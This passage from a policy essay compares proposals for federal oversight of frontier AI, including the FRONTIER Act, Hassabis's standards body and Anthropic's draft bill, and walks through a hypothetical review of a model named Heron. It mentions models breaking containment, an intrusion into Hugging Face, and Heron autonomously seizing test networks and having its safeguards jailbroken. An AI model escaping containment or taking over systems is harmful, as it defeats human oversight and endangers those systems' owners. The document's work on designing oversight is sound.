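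King praises this flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, and so does Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification and has been affiliated with Ball. They have a point, since a test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2027. But the bill's standard for acceptable safeguards is also very flexible. A developer's safeguards pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

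Suppose a model was expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss would be $100 billion, less than the benefits, so the model would pass. Most people would surely want the developer to reduce that chance first, especially if it could do so cheaply. The Under Secretary could add stricter minimum requirements, but the bill doesn't require her to.

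The FRONTIER Act also does little to supply the official who would implement it with experts. The bill creates her position in a single definition, and its only fees pay for a register of developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. Even if everyone met the bill's deadlines and the first licence was issued as soon as the rules were ready, the largest developers could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring a verifier.

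### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

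The order must describe what creates the danger, what would end the restriction and how the developer could fix the problem, if it can. A developer that applies within ten days gets a hearing and a decision within another 30 days, and the Secretary has to justify the order. A longer order needs written findings and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes new findings. This is a proper deadline with a default, but it limits the length of the restriction, not the length of a review.

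Anthropic would have learned much more from such an order than it says it learned from the Commerce Department's June letter. But it could not have gone to court any sooner, except to argue that the law was unconstitutional, because judges may review only the longer orders. Fable 5 was back on sale in under three weeks.

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this power as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a court would have to decide whether that was the same concern.

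The bill remains in committee. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the House referred it to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. Trahan published an outline of a new version on November 19, but not the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July text barred states from imposing new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

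The new version of the bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November, so Trahan may not need his support to pass it in the House, but she will have to reintroduce it because the current Congress ends in early January.

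### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Hassabis proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

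Under Hassabis's proposal, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on the body's benchmarks. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and eventually use questions that the laboratories had never seen.

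His plan is the clearest of the group on how standards would be revised, and it would eventually produce a real pass or fail. But he doesn't specify who decides when the tests are reliable enough to become compulsory, and the developers that pay for the body could keep finding reasons to wait. He also doesn't say what happens if a review takes longer than 30 days, and he includes no appeals process. FINRA's could serve as a model, since a broker it disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

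The plan was popular with the people it would regulate. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports praise from Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) adds the heads of Block and Box. OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June, and Anthropic had also published a framework. Ball says all three laboratories are sympathetic to private verification in some form, and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test models and help develop standards. The laboratories agree much less about who should be able to stop a release.

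Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House Accord that Google and five other companies signed in September created no such body.

### Third Way's review and Anthropic's bill

Sexton objects that neither House text requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. His design for Third Way would require that decision. The reviewer could be CAISI, with at least $100 million a year in funding, or a licensed private verifier. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model first, and any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

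He acknowledges that a government reviewer might be slow and would give the White House a way to influence releases, while a private one would depend on the companies for money and have more trouble getting classified information. But he leaves others to set the time limit and the pass mark, and a compulsory review without a pass mark could easily become a slower version of what happened to GPT-5.6.

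Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on October 16, would give a judge the final decision on suspending a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each laboratory and its models. If they found an imminent danger on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, they would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the department could not act alone and that other agencies could not act.

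Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. He argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considers the draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, with almost no power to write rules. But *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as seeing a case for limiting both that power and the power to take models down if one doesn't trust the president to use them responsibly. He also prefers the draft bill's provisions on auditors' access to information.

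Both fears are reasonable after June. A sensible compromise would let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once but require a judge to approve the suspension within a few days, instead of after the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act could allow.

Mowshowitz also objects to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which the intrusion into Hugging Face did not come close to meeting. This is a good criticism of the power to block, but it is less fair on reporting, since Anthropic's draft requires a company to report a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company would revise the parts that override state law and was still working out how to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. Anthropic had shared the text with only a few congressional offices.

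| | Ball's verifiers | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Hassabis's body | Third Way | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Highly paid private auditors | Licensed verifiers, but a thinly defined federal office | Industry-funded experts and national laboratories | A larger CAISI or licensed verifiers | Registered evaluators |
| Public trigger | The largest laboratories, no figure | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and spending | Benchmark scores | Training volume and capability, no figures | Frontier models |
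| Test method | Audit against the company's framework | Each verifier's approved plan | Written by the body | CAISI or verifiers decide | Periodic outside evaluation |
| Pass mark | The company's own, at first | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Set by the body | "Safe to release", undefined | No imminent risk above a casualty or damage limit |
| Review deadline and default | No release review | No release review; orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Up to 30 days, no default | Temporary decisions, no period given | Release unless a judge objects |
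| Reasons and appeal | Not described | Written reasons, hearing, later a court | Not described | Public reasoning, no appeal described | A judge decides |
| Scheduled revision | Periodic framework updates | Yearly for framework rules | Perhaps quarterly | Continuous, no dates | Very little rulemaking |

### Choosing a measure that lasts

A trigger based on training computation is simple but becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Ball's 2025 paper puts the efficiency improvement at about 400% a year, which means the same computation achieves five times as much after a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model well below the threshold.

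As computing gets cheaper, the threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, including some from small companies that can't afford the paperwork. Officials could raise the threshold to exempt those models, but they would have to lower it to cover the efficient models that fall below it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary only raise it. She must consider advances in efficiency when she does, but she can't extend coverage to the efficient models, which are the greater worry.

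The FRONTIER Act fixes a problem with early thresholds. Ball points out that they missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their skill from further training after the main run. The Act counts that further training, but not the computation a model uses when it answers.

Hassabis would instead measure capability with benchmarks. These also become outdated, but for a different reason. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can't tell them apart. UK AISI had this problem when Mythos Preview completed all of the institute's longest tasks. Replacing the benchmarks every quarter helps, but a new test may be harder or easier than the old one, so the body would have to run both on the same models for a while to keep the threshold at the same level of capability.

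OpenAI suggested a measure that doesn't become outdated so quickly. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

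A language model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options each time. Perfect prediction scores 1, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it still shows small improvements long after a model has reached full marks on an exam.

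Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

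Kaplan has the stronger case if perplexity is used to decide whether a model is safe. Perplexity can't distinguish a model with strong safeguards from the same model without them, and those safeguards were the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perplexity looks more useful as one of several triggers, because a large drop would be a reason to test a model even if nobody yet knew what it could do. A law could then name the harms to prevent and let a body choose and change the measures, but someone must be able to lower a threshold as well as raise it.

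### Safety cases and levels of assurance

No test of biological weapons risk or loss-of-control risk is good enough to support a numerical pass mark. A reviewer could instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim in the argument rests on narrower claims, and those rest on evidence.

A developer might claim that selling access to its model will not help a novice make a pathogen. It could support this by showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or that safeguards keep novices from getting it. The second argument needs evidence that skilled attackers failed to break the safeguards, and that the developer would notice if someone later succeeded and could respond in time. The reviewer looks for the weakest step. If the only evidence of fast detection is a drill from before the last major update, the developer has to run another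 drill.

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. But safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger.

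The same could happen with AI, since the developer writes the safety case and wants to release the model. A safety case can therefore replace a fixed number, but experts still have to review it. This review requires better staff than a numerical test does, because they have to notice what the developer left out.

The reliability of an audit depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at the highest they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

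The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a rigorous audit can still find poor safeguards. They would still be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act, which requires a verifier to list the limits on its access but gives readers no simple way to compare reports. A standard could require a higher level for more dangerous models, and a developer that announced it had "passed an audit" would have to disclose the audit's level.

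### Capture and antitrust

Under Ball's plan, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, AI companies pay the evaluators who check them. Anthropic's draft forbids tying the payment to the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to give the company a favorable result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

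The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. This is a good rule but hard to apply, because many of the experts have worked for the laboratories. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Without some protection, few firms would take on the work. But the main penalty left is losing the licence, which after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent the harm.

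A better safeguard would be for the government to assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. There are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more qualified auditors, so assignment would be less random, but a developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report.

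The body Hassabis proposed has a similar weakness, because the companies would pay for it and at first help write its tests. AI executives made a comparable offer to the G7 governments in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society took part in the process and the results were enforceable.

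Competitors who write rules together can also break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court ruled that their hope that governments would adopt the standard did not shield them from an antitrust claim. Large AI developers could likewise write a rule in the name of safety that excludes open models or small rivals.

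Ball notes that laboratories could get into legal trouble even for exchanging safety information directly, and sees a government or private intermediary as the solution. An intermediary should work for test results and jailbreak reports. Hassabis's suggestion that his proposed body might coordinate a slowdown is legally riskier, since an agreement among rivals to produce less is close to what antitrust law most clearly forbids. Federal supervision might protect such an agreement, but a statute would be safer. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

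### Regulating models or companies

Ball would regulate the company as a whole and put less emphasis on each release. Developers already adjust their models almost weekly, and future models may keep learning while people use them, or differ for every user. A reviewer who approved one version would soon be responsible for another. Reviewing the company would also cover its security, how its managers make decisions, and the models it uses only internally.

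The argument for certifying a company's governance is convincing for dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as the accidents of July 2026, but less so for decisions about release. A well-run company can still make a dangerous model, and a hospital can learn little from its supplier's certificate about whether a particular jailbreak still works.

Thresholds based on a company's size can also miss a newcomer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that spent $300 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, and the Secretary could suspend the model. But the startup would not need a framework, auditor or verifier. If it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the act would not apply to it at all, however dangerous the model was.

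A workable law probably needs both continuous oversight of the few largest companies and a test of dangerous capabilities for any model that reaches the trigger, whoever made it. Small changes to a model could go ahead under the company's existing oversight, while new tools, weaker safeguards or the publication of its weights would require another review.

### One model's review, day by day

In this hypothetical example, which uses invented figures, a model named Heron is subject to a law that meets all seven requirements. The law's published trigger requires a review of any model that takes over a reference network without human help at least once in ten attempts. Two months before the planned release, the developer runs this test on an unfinished version, which succeeds twice. The developer now knows that it faces a review and agrees on a test plan with the standards body. An inspector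 checks that the test machines are not connected to the internet.

On day 1, the developer submits the finished model, its safeguards and a safety case on biological weapons. The reviewers have 30 days, which they may extend once by 14 days.

From day 2 to day 9, specialists have Heron attack secret networks built to a published specification. It gains control of 14 of 40 undefended networks and none of 40 defended ones. Zero successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Under the published rules, a model with these results may go on general sale if its safeguards survive 300 hours of skilled attack without a universal jailbreak and refuse no more than 5% of legitimate security requests.

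On day 11, testers find a universal jailbreak after 140 hours. On day 12, the developer receives a written notice of the standard it failed to meet, the evidence, and what it must show in a second attempt.

Over days 17 to 19, a new filter stops the jailbreak but refuses 8% of legitimate requests, so the developer adjusts it until it refuses 4%.

From day 20 to day 27, a new team spends another 300 hours attacking the safeguards. Meanwhile, biologists reject one step of the safety case because the developer tested its model only with people who had no laboratory experience. The developer agrees to block a group of questions until it has also tested the model with trained students.

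On day 28, the reviewers extend the deadline to day 44 because one of the attackers' techniques works on a few dangerous requests and they want to know whether it works on more. They publish their reasons without describing the technique. Hospitals, utilities and software maintainers that meet published criteria can start using Heron in the meantime.

On day 38, the technique turns out to be narrow. The reviewers allow the developer to sell access through its own servers but not to publish the weights, since anyone who had them could remove the safeguards. The same terms would have applied by default if the reviewers had missed the day 44 deadline.

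On day 45, the developer appeals the decision on weights to a panel that took no part in the review. The panel upholds the decision in writing by day 59, and the developer can still go to court.

On day 90, the body publishes its quarterly revision. Newer models can now take over every undefended network, so it replaces those networks with harder ones and tests Heron on both sets to compare them. It also reconsiders the 300-hour requirement, which was a guess. If criminals broke Heron's safeguards within a week of release, the next model's safeguards will have to last longer.

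The public waits 38 days for Heron, almost three times as long as for GPT-5.6. Much of that delay comes from a failed safeguard, and the developer knew what was wrong by day 12.
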